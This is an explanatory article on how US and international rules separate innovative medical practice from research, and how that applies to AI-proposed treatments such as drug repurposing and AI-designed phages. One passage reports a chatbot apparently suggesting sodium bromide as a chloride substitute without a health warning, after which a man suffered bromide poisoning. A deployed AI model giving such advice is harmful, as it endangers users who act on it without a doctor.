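# AI-proposed medical treatments and the boundary between innovative practice and research

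## What separates treating a patient from doing research on one?

Innovative practice is the use of a new, untested or non-standard treatment to care for a patient outside a research study. Doctors have long done this, and in the United States they need no ethics board's permission for most of it. But a doctor who wants to study the same treatment must usually first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to the people in a study and can refuse it. Many countries call this a research ethics committee. The distinction now matters for AI because AI systems have begun to suggest, and sometimes design, treatments that no doctor has given for the disease in question.

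US rules treat a trial as research because of what the investigators set out to learn from it, not because of the drug it uses. Suppose two people with the same rare disease take the same old blood-pressure pill. One takes it because her doctor thinks it is her best chance. The other takes it because he was assigned it in a trial, and the investigators will compare him with patients who got something else. Only the second is taking part in research, even though the risk may be the same for both.

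The woman's prescription is off-label use, which means prescribing an approved drug for a disease or patient group, or at a dose, that its approval does not cover. This is ordinary practice in the US. If the drug harms her, malpractice law determines whether the doctor is liable, based on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable clinician would have done in the circumstances.

### Why Congress asked for a line

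The sharp distinction between treating patients and doing research on them dates from the 1970s. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, reconstruct its origins from Senate hearings and meeting transcripts. Senator Edward Kennedy held the hearings on human experimentation from February to July 1973, and his opening statement dealt as much with ordinary medicine as with laboratories. Kennedy said that doctors had almost unlimited freedom in treating their patients and little quality control, so new techniques spread before anyone understood them. He saw no malice in this, but he wanted research to validate an innovation before it entered general use, and he asked whether the country could tolerate the individual physician as "the sole determinant of the safety of an experimental procedure".

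When Kennedy asked Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist who taught law, to list the hardest questions a future national commission would face, Katz began with the boundaries between research and therapy. He warned of "an increasing trend to label certain studies not as experiments but as therapy", because therapy fell outside the existing guidelines. Beauchamp and Saghai found no other witness in five months of hearings who spoke of "boundaries". The word later appeared in the law Congress passed in July 1974, and they think Katz's testimony is the likely source.

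Legislators worried that doctors could use new or poorly validated treatments without outside oversight. They also worried that investigators could avoid review by calling a study "therapy", since no one had defined research clearly enough to prevent this. A good definition of research solves the second problem but not the first, because innovative treatment that is not classed as research still has no outside oversight.

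The National Research Act of 1974 created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The Commission's tasks included considering the boundaries between research and "the accepted and routine practice of medicine". It met 43 times between December 1974 and September 1978, and advised the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department had issued its first formal regulations on human subjects only in May 1974.

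### The Belmont test

The Commission's answer fills a few short paragraphs at the front of the Belmont Report, whose name comes from the conference centre where members met in February 1976. The government published it in April 1979, and the text is available in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*. Beauchamp and Saghai break the test into five conditions. An intervention counts as practice if:

- its purpose is diagnosis, preventive treatment or therapy;
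- its design is solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient;
- it has a reasonable expectation of success.

An activity counts as research if:

- it tests a hypothesis, usually under a formal protocol, meaning a written plan with an objective and a set of procedures for reaching it;
- its design is to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, such as theories, principles and statements of relationships.

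Some of these conditions separate treatment from research much better than others. A therapeutic purpose does little to distinguish them, since a trial of a cancer drug also gives people therapy. The word "solely" is less strict than it looks. Late in their work the commissioners noticed that a blood donor gets no medical benefit from giving blood, and that vaccination protects other people as well as the recipient. They therefore put "for the most part" in front of the definition of practice and added a footnote saying that a procedure that also benefits someone else is still practice and needs no review as research.

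A reasonable expectation of success is the hardest condition for an untested treatment to meet. The Commission set no threshold for it and did not say who should judge whether a doctor's expectation was reasonable.

Research typically follows a protocol but does not need one. On Beauchamp and Saghai's reading, however, all research must seek generalizable knowledge. A doctor who orders a blood test, or who tries a second drug after the first has failed, learns something about that patient. An investigator wants a result that will also hold for other patients.

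The two definitions do not cover everything doctors do. For example, a doctor might make a last attempt to save a dying patient with a drug that almost certainly will not work, with no plan to learn anything beyond the case. The attempt lacks the expectation of success that the definition of practice requires, so it is doubtful that it counts as practice. It is not research either, because it does not aim at a general result. Only research triggers IRB review, so an IRB would not review it. The commissioners seem to have knowingly accepted this kind of gap. They reasoned similarly about blood donation, concluding that it was not research, whether or not it was practice, and that IRBs needed a clear definition of research.

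The Belmont Report states that a clinician's significant departure from accepted practice "does not, in and of itself, constitute research". A procedure may be "experimental" in the sense of new, untested or different and still fall outside the research rules. "Radically new procedures", however, should be formally studied at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. The report gives the responsibility for insisting on this to medical practice committees, for example, which oversee ordinary care within hospitals and the profession and are separate from institutional review boards (IRBs).

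That qualification matters a great deal, but it lacks detail. The Commission did not explain what counts as "radically new" or how many patients can be treated before the early stage ends, and it set no consequence for a committee that fails to insist on formal research. Unlike in most of its other reports, the Commission proposed no specific administrative action in the Belmont Report. It asked the department to adopt the whole text as a statement of policy.

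The section closes with a rule for mixed cases: any activity that contains an element of research should undergo review. That rule was meant to address Katz's problem of studies presented as treatment.

### Levine's objection

The first paper that the National Commission discussed on the question, now in its *Appendix to Belmont Report*, was by Robert Levine, chief of clinical pharmacology at Yale and a consultant to the Commission's staff. Writing in July 1975, Levine concluded that no line could separate research from practice, because of "the impossibility of describing mutually exclusive subsets" of what health professionals do. He thought it fortunate that the Commission's task did not require sharp definitions.

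Levine began by noting that a doctor's care of one patient consists of many separate actions, of which two or three in a hundred may be research. A physician with an unusual case might order more tests than good care requires, hoping to publish a case report. Levine also pointed out that people classify these actions in two ways. Individual doctors go by intent, and call an action practice if they mean to do their best for the patient. Peer panels and regulators go by whether the profession or an agency has approved the method. These criteria often give different results. Doctors had come to regard propranolol as a drug of choice for high blood pressure, Levine wrote, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could lag many years behind in recognizing such uses.

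In an addendum that September, Levine defined innovative therapy broadly. It included wholly new treatments as well as old ones put to a new purpose or given at a new dose or in a new combination. His example was aspirin, a painkiller that doctors had recently begun to use against blood clotting. When a treatment departed substantively from customary practice, Levine wanted an IRB to review it as research and the doctor to tell the patient that research was part of the purpose. He allowed an exception for emergencies in which a patient's life was at stake, no alternative existed and the hospital had no means of collecting proper data.

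His reason was that a treatment is very hard to test once it has become customary. He cited a review, begun in 1966, of drugs that entered the US market between 1938 and 1962. Many that the reviewers rated only "probably" or "possibly" effective were still on sale in 1975, though nobody had supplied the missing evidence. He also listed operations that surgeons had performed for years and then abandoned as dangerous, including routine tonsillectomy.

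Levine listed computerized approaches to diagnosis and treatment among the changes to health care that might be experimental. He noted that such a system could make and carry out a treatment decision without a physician's input, but he left the ethical and regulatory implications open. Under his 1975 scheme, though, giving an old drug for a new disease would ordinarily have gone to an IRB, whether a person or a computer had proposed it.

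In February 1976, however, a Commission subcommittee under Donald Seldin, a professor of medicine from Dallas, drafted three successive statements on boundaries. Under the new wording, research and accepted practice could coexist in one activity but "do not reside along a continuum". Beauchamp and Saghai call this the segregation model, and their history suggests several reasons for the change. Levine had defined research largely by its aim of gaining new knowledge, but the commissioners saw that diagnosis also produces new knowledge. They invented the phrase "generalizable knowledge" to distinguish research from diagnosis. They were also responsible for protecting research subjects, and an IRB can apply a sharp definition more easily than a continuum.

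Levine himself changed his mind and ended up writing the definitions. In a 2004 interview with the federal Office for Human Research Protections, published as *Robert Levine*, he said he would have based the distinction on the doctor's intent, but the commissioner Joseph Brady was a radical behaviourist, and radical behaviourists do not accept that intent exists. The finished text relies on what an activity is "designed" to do. Levine said the Commission was asked to find the boundary between research and practice and in effect replied, "There is no boundary". He compared the task to looking for the border between North Dakota and Nebraska, which do not touch. On this view, research and practice are different kinds of thing, and the confusion comes when people do research on new practices.

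That position is coherent, but it depends on what "generalizable" means. Beauchamp and Saghai note that the commissioners hardly debated this, and that neither regulators nor bioethicists had carefully analysed the term by the time the two were writing. Levine's early worry therefore remained, but the question changed from "is this research or practice?" to "is this knowledge generalizable?" A doctor who treats one patient and hopes the next will benefit can find the second question just as hard to answer.

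### Why the Commission left innovation alone

By Beauchamp and Saghai's account, the commissioners behind the Belmont Report were alarmed by how much everyday care relied on treatments that nobody had properly tested, including off-label uses. Stephen Toulmin, a staff member, suspected that Congress had simply assumed research to be more dangerous than normal practice. He and others thought that some innovative therapies might well carry more risk than a well-designed study. The transcripts therefore suggest that the report was not a finding that practice is safe enough to run without review.

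Early drafts went further than the published text by requiring the committees that reviewed practice to develop ways of systematically appraising insufficiently validated techniques already in use. The Commission dropped this requirement when it cut four pages on boundaries to four short paragraphs. A limited version reappeared in a separate Commission report on health services that the department ran or paid for.

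Beauchamp and Saghai attribute the retreat largely to politics. Their strongest evidence comes from the commissioner Robert Cooke, who kept reminding colleagues that Congress had raised the boundary question because of unsupervised innovative therapy. Cooke also explained that the Commission could not act on this concern because it had no authority over medical practice. A law granting that authority, he said, "would have raised such a fuss in Congress and in organized medicine" that the Commission would never have existed.

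The quotation supports a slightly narrower claim than the one Beauchamp and Saghai build on it. Cooke was describing how the statute came to be written in 1974, not a vote in 1976 or 1978 at which members gave up a plan to regulate doctors. Political pressure had limited what the Commission could examine from the start, and that limited mandate was enough to explain its silence. (Beauchamp was not an outsider, since he had written one of the Commission's background papers.) Still, on either reading, the Commission never concluded that innovative practice needed no oversight. It left the matter to hospital committees because it had no power to do more.

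### The wording now in force

The Common Rule, first published in 1991, carries the Belmont distinction into US regulation. It covers federally supported research on people and works mainly through institutional review boards (IRBs), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as "a systematic investigation", including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Unless an exemption or waiver applies, an institution must certify that an IRB has approved a federally supported study before it begins.

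The regulations kept Belmont's condition that research be designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, but dropped the hypothesis and the protocol and roughly replaced them with the word "systematic." They do not define practice. The definition of research expressly excludes four kinds of activity: scholarship and journalism about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national security operations. Innovative treatment is not on that list. It avoids review only when it does not meet the definition, so someone has to decide in each case whether it does. Belmont's advice about radically new procedures did not become a regulation. The remaining link to Belmont is a general requirement that agency heads' decisions about whether an activity is covered be consistent with its ethical principles.

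The FDA has its own definition, based on experiments with a "test article", according to guidance from Marshall University. The Common Rule may change soon. Allison Gill, a critic of the Trump administration, reported in September 2026 that HHS had given notice of a forthcoming rule to revise it (*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*). The revision Gill describes concerns what counts as undue influence on vulnerable subjects, and would not change how the Common Rule distinguishes research from practice.

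Hospitals apply this distinction fairly literally. Under a 2021 University of Pittsburgh policy, a new clinical procedure needs no IRB approval unless it meets the definition of research. Doctors instead take a new use of a drug to the hospital system's pharmacy and therapeutics committee, and a new device to a department head or a surgical oversight committee. The policy quotes Belmont's sentence about testing a hypothesis but attributes it to the federal regulations, which don't contain those words. The error is harmless, but it suggests how much hospitals have come to rely on the Belmont Report, which has no legal force of its own.

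For physicians in other countries, the nearest equivalent is the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of research ethics that the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964. Its 2024 revision covers the use of unproven interventions to treat an individual patient when approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient cannot enrol in a trial. The physician must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. Physicians must also record and share data when appropriate and avoid compromising clinical trials, and researchers should afterwards study the intervention. Physicians must never use such interventions to get around the protections for research participants.

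The 2013 version said a physician "may use" an unproven intervention if, in the physician's judgement, it offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people took "may use" as a right and relied on it to justify treatments already proven ineffective. The association therefore tightened the wording, and the new paragraph contains no such permission. It also goes further than Belmont by calling for later research on every unproven intervention, however modest, whereas the Commission singled out radically new ones. But it does not require an ethics committee to approve the treatment beforehand. The physician must consult an expert, but the paragraph does not specify who that should be.

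## What treatments have AI systems proposed, and how do they differ from a doctor's idea?

An AI-proposed intervention is a treatment, use, dose, combination or procedure that an AI system first suggested or designed, with little or no earlier human use for that purpose. The best-documented treatments that AI systems have proposed are existing drugs for diseases they weren't previously used to treat, which Robert Levine counted as innovative therapy in 1975. In October 2026, a company announced that a patient had received viruses designed by an AI system for that person's infection. Giving a patient an unapproved product such as these viruses requires the FDA's authorization, while off-label prescribing does not. Both kinds of treatment can meet the definition, but several well-known cases fit it less well than their headlines suggest.

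### An arthritis drug for Castleman disease

Idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease is a rare disorder in which the body makes far too many cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal each other. Lymph nodes swell, organs can fail, and 25–35% of patients die within five years. Siltuximab, the only FDA-approved drug for the disease, blocks a cytokine called interleukin-6 and works in 40–50% of patients.

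A 2025 letter by Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease*, describes a man with a severe form of the disease who had relapsed five times and was preparing for hospice care. He received adalimumab, a common drug for arthritis and Crohn's disease that blocks the cytokine tumor necrosis factor (TNF). His blood tests and organ function recovered within 60 days. When the letter was published, he had been in remission for 22 months, his longest remission since diagnosis.

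Two lines of evidence pointed to adalimumab, a TNF blocker. The researchers compared blood proteins from 26 patients and 15 healthy people, and found more TNF signaling in the patients. When they stimulated immune cells in a dish, 43% of one type of T cell from patients produced TNF, compared with 17% from healthy donors. In parallel, a machine learning program scored every FDA-approved drug against every disease, and for Castleman disease it ranked adalimumab highest after the interleukin-6 blockers. A researcher with only the laboratory results could well have chosen a TNF blocker too, so the case is better evidence for the drug than for the program.

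Two doctors, David Fajgenbaum and Luke Chen, decided to try it, according to Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025). Fajgenbaum, the University of Pennsylvania researcher who led the study, has Castleman disease himself, and a repurposed drug has kept him in remission for more than a decade. Chen was the patient's hematologist at Vancouver General Hospital. The prescription was off-label, and by Penn's account nobody had given a TNF blocker for this disease before.

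The patient kept taking some of his earlier drugs alongside adalimumab. He had relapsed on those drugs, so adalimumab is the most likely reason for his recovery, but one case is not enough to be sure. Another university page, Penn Medicine's *Terminally Ill Patient ‘Cured’ of Immune Illness After AI IDs Drug*, calls the treatment a "clinical trial", an unusual term for giving one drug to one patient without a comparison group.

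### How a knowledge graph produces a score

Fajgenbaum explains in *Every Cure* (Marrs-Riggs and Roche, 2025) that the program works from a knowledge graph, a map of what biologists and doctors have published. Each drug, disease, gene and protein has one place on the map, and a line joins any two that have a known relationship. For example, a line joins interleukin-6 to Castleman disease because interleukin-6 is high in that disease. The map holds tens of millions of concepts and relationships.

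To turn the map into scores, programmers train an algorithm on drug-disease pairs for which they already know whether the drug treats the disease. The algorithm learns which patterns of connection tend to mark the successful pairs. It then scores pairs that nobody has tried, such as adalimumab and Castleman disease, giving higher scores to those that more closely resemble the successful ones. About 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases make roughly 75 million pairs. Fajgenbaum said that scoring them all takes about 17 hours, down from around 100 days at the start.

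The AI tool scores treatments from 0 to 0.99. It gave the TNF blocker 0.83 for Castleman disease and the known treatments 0.87 and 0.89, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn used an AI tool matched a patient’s rare disease*. Fajgenbaum told the newspaper that people already knew which genes the drug affected and which genes the disease involved, but had not noticed the overlap.

A score of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of patients will get better. Siltuximab, an established treatment for the disease, works in at most half of patients. It is unsurprising that established treatments score well, because the published knowledge behind the map presumably includes doctors' use of them. Only tests in patients can show how often high-scoring but untried drugs work.

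The score also applies to the disease as a whole rather than to an individual patient. The Inquirer wrote that Fajgenbaum ran lab work through the tool, but the published letter describes a program that ranks drugs for Castleman disease in general. On that description, the ranking did not account for this man's other drugs or the state of his kidneys, which his doctors had to consider.

A separate part of the program searches the map for a chain of links that might explain why a drug would work. For adalimumab, the chain included inhibition of CD4 T cells, the same broad family of cells in which the laboratory team had found excess TNF. This agreement is encouraging, although the map and the laboratory team drew on the same published biology.

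Fajgenbaum co-founded a nonprofit, Every Cure, in 2022 to do this across all diseases. The Inquirer reported that it had $108 million in federal contracts and private financing. Its staff sort promising drug-disease pairs by what each still needs. Some need laboratory work and others need a clinical trial. A few have already been tested in trials, but doctors do not use the drug much. Every Cure hopes to find treatments for 15 to 25 diseases by 2030.

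### Joseph Coates and the disputed combination

Joseph Coates was 37 and close to death from POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder that damages nerves and organs. His kidneys had failed and fluid had collected around his heart, according to *Clinician Recognition* (2025), a page from Valley Medical Center, the Washington State hospital that treated him. He was in intensive care on drugs to maintain his blood pressure, and his doctors were discussing palliative care.

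Coates's girlfriend, Tara Theobald, emailed Fajgenbaum, whom the couple had met at a rare disease meeting a year earlier. He replied by the next morning, according to a New York Times account excerpted in OODA Loop's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*. He suggested a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that nobody had tested for the disorder. Coates began to respond within a week. After four months he was well enough for a stem cell transplant, which he had been too sick to receive before. Valley reported that he was still in remission nearly two years later.

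The two institutions disagree about what the AI system contributed. Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* reports that an AI model generated the whole combination. Valley credits the AI system only with the chemotherapy, and says Coates's oncologist, Wayne Gao, added the immunotherapy and steroids because he saw that such a sick patient needed something different. If Valley is right, a doctor designed the treatment using a suggestion from the AI system. Valley wrote its page to honor Gao, so it may overstate his role, but he was also the doctor who gave the treatment.

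It is also hard to tell how new the combination was, because neither the Inquirer nor Valley names the drugs. The Inquirer describes the match only as a medication commonly used for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors already give various combinations of myeloma drugs to POEMS patients who cannot have a transplant, according to Cleveland Clinic's *POEMS rare often misdiagnosed and disabling if not properly treated*. Some of those combinations look much like the one described for Coates. Johnson & Johnson's *DARZALEX + DARZALEX FASPRO*, a summary for doctors about its antibody drug daratumumab, describes a 2023 Mayo Clinic report on people whose POEMS had returned. Twelve of 16 treatments based on daratumumab produced a response, and three of the 16 included the chemotherapy drug cyclophosphamide. Coates's exact combination may still have been new, but an experienced myeloma specialist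 might have thought of something close to it.

Gao could prescribe the drugs off-label, as with adalimumab. Both patients did remarkably well, which is partly why their stories are famous. Fajgenbaum told Marrs-Riggs and Roche that Every Cure could not help some patients, but he did not say how many people had taken a drug the program suggested and not benefited. Without that number, the two recoveries are weak evidence of how often such suggestions succeed.

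### Viruses designed for one patient's infection

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. Doctors in parts of Eastern Europe have used them against infections for more than a century. A phage usually attacks only certain strains, so a laboratory has to test the patient's bacteria against different phages to find one that works, and sometimes none does.

Radical Numerics (2026), a start-up, set out to design the phage instead. Its model, Omnii-1, is a genome language model. It learns patterns from DNA, much as a chatbot learns from text which words tend to follow others, and can then write new stretches of DNA that resemble natural ones.

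Most such designs fail. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute in California built an earlier model, Evo 2, and had it generate 700,000 phage genomes, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Startup Claims To Use AI-Created Viruses To Treat a Patient* (2026). The team made DNA for 285 and got 16 working viruses, or about one in 18. They based the designs on a phage called ΦX174 because its genome is tiny, with fewer than 6,000 base pairs against 3 billion in a human, according to Stanford University (2026). Even so, a single mutation can ruin a genome of that size. Some mixtures of the new phages overcame two strains of *E. coli* resistant to ΦX174-like phages, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, which also reported urgent questions about biosafety and biosecurity.

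Three members of the Evo team left to found Radical Numerics, where researchers took a more modest approach with another phage, T7, keeping most of the virus and redesigning the six leg-like parts that it uses to grip a bacterium. In one experiment they made variants with 11 to 15 changes to the protein's building blocks. They recovered 69.9% of the variants designed by the model Omnii-1, against 4.8% of variants with random changes, according to EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026). The company treats recovery as a sign that a variant is viable. The gap is large enough to show that the model has learned something about which changes a phage can survive.

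In a second test, reported in *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026), the company used Omnii-1 to recommend phages that would be active against 37 strains of *E. coli* absent from its training data. At least one of its two recommendations was active for 91.4% of eligible strains, a better result than two specialized prediction systems achieved. That percentage matches 32 of 35 strains but no whole number out of 37, so two strains probably did not qualify. The figure measures how well the model picks phages that attack bacteria in a laboratory, not how often patients are cured or how often the model's own designs work.

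The patient had an *E. coli* infection that had resisted antibiotics and all the available phages. The researchers trained Omnii on information about the resistant strain and had it design T7 phages with legs that could grip those bacteria. They made the DNA and put it into other bacteria, which produced the phages. After safety tests, the company presented the phages to the patient's doctors. The FDA authorized their use through a single-patient investigational new drug application (IND) under expanded access, which lets seriously ill people receive unapproved products outside a trial. The Times still called this a trial, much as Penn had done with adalimumab.

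In the laboratory, the mixture of phages eliminated bacteria taken from the patient. Radical Numerics has not disclosed whether the patient recovered, or who the doctors were. The company wrote in its technical report that even limited clinical details could identify the patient, and that one patient could not establish safety or efficacy. Both points are fair, but without the outcome, the case shows only that a company can design a phage for one patient and get it to them legally. Other doctors would not know from this case whether the treatment cured the patient or caused a bad reaction.

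Patient privacy does not always prevent doctors from disclosing results. Doctors at the University of California San Diego gave another experimental phage therapy, SNIPR001, under compassionate use to a man who had no other options. According to pharmaphorum's *SNIPR phage therapy clears MDR infection in first patient*, his mass of infected tissue shrank from 745 to 82 cubic centimeters over a year, and his doctors found no harmful side effects. He was also taking antibiotics, so the phages may not account for all of the improvement, but other doctors at least have a result to examine. Bender said Radical Numerics plans to submit its findings for peer review and will release clinical details subject to consent.

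### Patients who ask an AI system themselves

In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, technology entrepreneur Steve Brown described his treatment for AL amyloidosis, a disease related to multiple myeloma in which abnormal proteins damage the organs. His oncologist prescribed the standard four-drug treatment, but its effect leveled off after a month. Brown had built several AI agents on commercial models and given them his medical records. From his biopsy results, the agents identified a genetic change that can make the disease very sensitive to the drug venetoclax. They suggested that he ask his oncologist about switching to venetoclax and daratumumab immediately.

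Brown also consulted specialists at several cancer centers, including the lead investigator of a proposed trial of that combination. The trial had been cancelled because too few eligible patients could be found. He now takes the two drugs off-label and reports a complete response, though the journal labels such columns anecdotal and Brown has since launched an AI app for cancer patients. Some major cancer centers were already using venetoclax off-label for this form of the disease. By his account, the agents brought him an idea that specialists already had. That may be very valuable to a patient, but it is an AI-proposed treatment only in a loose sense.

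In 2025, physicians at the University of Washington reported a case that ended much worse. A 60-year-old man wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online. Three months later he went to hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and he began to hallucinate. He spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide.

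The physicians never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not establish what advice he had received. When they asked the chatbot what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have followed an answer that was correct for a different purpose. He could buy sodium bromide without a prescription, whereas Brown needed one for venetoclax, so a doctor had to agree with Brown's plan.

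### What differs from a doctor's hunch

AI systems propose untested treatments faster and in greater numbers than doctors, who have always had untested ideas of their own, as the National Commission's worries about everyday care showed. A doctor with an unusual patient might think of one or two untried drugs. Every Cure's program scores 75 million pairs in under a day. If only one pair in 10,000 looked promising, there would be 7,500 possible treatments, far more than anyone could test soon. With so many pairs, some of the best scores will also be high by luck. For now people limit the numbers, because someone at Every Cure has to choose which pairs to pursue, and the Arc Institute team built only 285 of its 700,000 genomes. Chatbots have no such limit, since a user can act on an answer minutes after reading it.

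A proposal from an AI system can also reach many clinics at once. Every doctor who consulted the same ranking for Castleman disease would find adalimumab in the same place. Fajgenbaum estimates that a few hundred people in the United States and a few thousand worldwide have a deadly flare-up of the disease each year, so one ranking could affect most of them. If the ranking were flawed, every doctor who followed it would make the same mistake, whereas doctors following their own hunches would make different ones.

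A television report or a famous physician can spread a doctor's idea quickly, with much the same effect as a shared model. Fajgenbaum said that prescriptions of leucovorin, an old drug, tripled after CBS aired a story about its use in children with delayed speech. Doctors had been studying that use for years without Every Cure's algorithm. Radical Numerics, by contrast, designed its phages for one patient's bacteria, so there is little reason to give the same product to a thousand people, although a flaw in the model could still affect many different designs.

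The reasoning behind an AI system's proposal may be hard to inspect. Adalimumab is a fairly easy case because a doctor can follow the chain of links from drug to disease and check each one against published research. But a separate part of the program found that chain, so the chain may not explain the drug's high score. Omnii-1's proposals are harder to follow because a biologist can see which parts of the virus it changed, but not why it produced one shape of leg rather than another. Doctors' hunches can be obscure too, and a doctor may make up the explanation afterwards. But a colleague can ask the doctor which patients prompted the idea and what would change their mind. For a designed phage, the best substitute for those questions is a direct test, such as checking whether it kills the patient's bacteria in a dish.

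Finally, an AI system has never looked after a patient. By Valley's account this mattered for Coates, because Gao changed the plan after seeing how ill he was. But many human proposals also come from people far from the patient. Fajgenbaum was in Philadelphia when he answered Theobald's email, and a laboratory scientist may never have treated anyone. No doctor has experience with a truly new use of a drug, whoever thought of it, but experience with the disease and the drug's usual side effects still helps. Coates and the Castleman patient both had doctors with that experience. The man who ate sodium bromide had no doctor involved until he reached the hospital.

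## Which rules apply to a given AI proposal?

US rules classify an untested treatment by the product, the purpose of using it and the people involved. It makes no difference whether a doctor or a computer thought of it. A drug that an AI system picked falls under the same rules as one that a doctor happened to remember. Four questions usually show which rules those are:

1. Has the FDA approved the product?
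2. Is the activity designed to produce generalizable knowledge?
3. Do federal rules cover the people carrying it out?
4. Is the AI software itself a medical device, or the subject of a study?

FDA rules and the Common Rule have different scopes, so whether each applies is a separate question. A treatment can be an "experiment" under FDA rules without being "research" under the Common Rule.

### Is the product approved?

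Section 312.3 of the FDA's drug regulations (eCFR) defines an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. An experiment on even one person is a clinical investigation, which normally requires an investigational new drug application (IND). The FDA's guidance for investigators, *Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs)* (2013), confirms that the number of patients makes no difference.

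A doctor who gives an unapproved drug to one dying patient is therefore conducting an experiment in the FDA's sense, even if she only wants to save the patient and has no plan to learn anything. The phages that Radical Numerics designed came under this rule because the legal definition of a biological product includes viruses. The rule applies even when there is no commercial motive.

The IND rules do not apply to off-label use of marketed drugs in the practice of medicine, according to the eCFR's *§ 312.2 Applicability*. This includes licensed biological products such as adalimumab, so a US doctor could have prescribed adalimumab for the Castleman patient, whose own hematologist worked in Vancouver. With marketed drugs, the doctor's intent does matter. The FDA treats off-label prescribing as medical practice because the primary intent is to treat an individual. A doctor who gives the same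 drug in a study to find out whether it works is running a clinical investigation.

Many AI proposals involve old drugs, and not all old drugs are marketed. Applied Clinical Trials' *When Does Innovative Care Become Clinical Research?* (2005) imagines a lung specialist who revives a compound that others had studied for asthma 30 years earlier. He gets an IRB's approval, which does not replace the FDA's, but never files an IND. The article compares him to an asthma researcher at Johns Hopkins who received an FDA warning letter in 2003 for giving volunteers an unapproved drug without an IND. Investigators who mix their own version of a marketed drug from raw ingredients have a similar problem, because the FDA does not regard the result as the marketed drug.

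Some studies of marketed drugs are exempt from the IND requirement. A study qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the investigators do not intend it to support a new approved use or another significant change to the drug's label;
- for a prescription drug, they do not intend it to support a significant change in advertising;
- nothing about the route, dose, patients or other circumstances significantly increases the drug's risks or makes them less acceptable;
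- the study complies with the rules on IRB review and informed consent;
- nobody uses the study to promote or commercialize the drug.

An exempt study still needs review by an IRB, so the exemption removes only the FDA's review. The FDA says the condition about risk has historically been the hardest to apply. Turning a pill into an injection can add serious risks, such as infection. A higher dose can too, though the agency gives cancer studies more latitude because oncologists have experience with high doses. Even a lower dose can be dangerous, since too little of an antiviral drug may lead to a resistant virus. Patients may also face more risk than the drug's usual users because they have a different disease, have weaker kidneys or take other medicines.

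When an AI system produces a ranking for a whole disease, the investigators still have to judge those last factors. They also make the initial decision about whether their own study is exempt, though they can ask the FDA for advice.

### Is the activity designed to produce generalizable knowledge?

The Common Rule's definition of research depends on purpose, as the Belmont test did. Doctors rarely write down their purpose when they try something new, so others have to infer it from what they do. Applied Clinical Trials suggests several signs of research. The doctor may have planned from the start to collect data on a series of patients, may keep separate data sheets and order tests that ordinary care would not include, or may give every patient the treatment in the same way, as if following an unwritten protocol.

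These are sensible clues, but the article goes too far in places. It counts the use of a drug for an unapproved purpose as a sign of research, whereas the FDA regards off-label care as ordinary practice. It also concludes that any departure from normal practice makes the patient a research subject, relying on a 1998 federal chart used to determine whether an intervention would be happening differently "but for this research". But that test makes sense only if there is already some research.

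When a doctor prescribes a drug that an AI program suggested, the program's developer may collect the outcome to find out how often its suggestions work. The doctor may then be providing care while the developer conducts research on the same prescription, so deciding which rules apply requires considering both purposes.

### Do federal rules cover the people involved?

An activity can meet the definition of research and still need no federal review. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct. The FDA's rules cover clinical investigations of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them, so a start-up testing an AI-designed drug in patients needs review even if its funding is private.

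NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* advises investigators that an AI study needs IRB review if it meets either the Common Rule's definition or the FDA's. (The title follows an executive order under which federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI.) Privately funded research that involves no FDA-regulated product can fall outside both sets of rules. For example, a private clinic might compare two versions of an AI-suggested operation in 40 patients, using standard instruments in their usual way. These federal rules would not require ethics review, even though the comparison is a systematic investigation and the clinic may want its results to guide other surgeons. A hospital, a state law or a medical journal might still require it.

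Nor do the rules do much about people who treat themselves, like the man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide.

### Is the AI software itself a device?

Software that recommends treatments may be a medical device, which the FDA regulates separately from the drug it recommends. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help clinicians make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

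- not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns such as genetic sequences;
- work from medical information, such as patient records, published studies and clinical guidelines;
- support a health professional's judgment with recommendations, without replacing or directing it;
- enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

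The requirement for independent review is especially hard to meet for an untried treatment. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show how its logic applies to the individual patient and point out missing information. The agency is worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too much.

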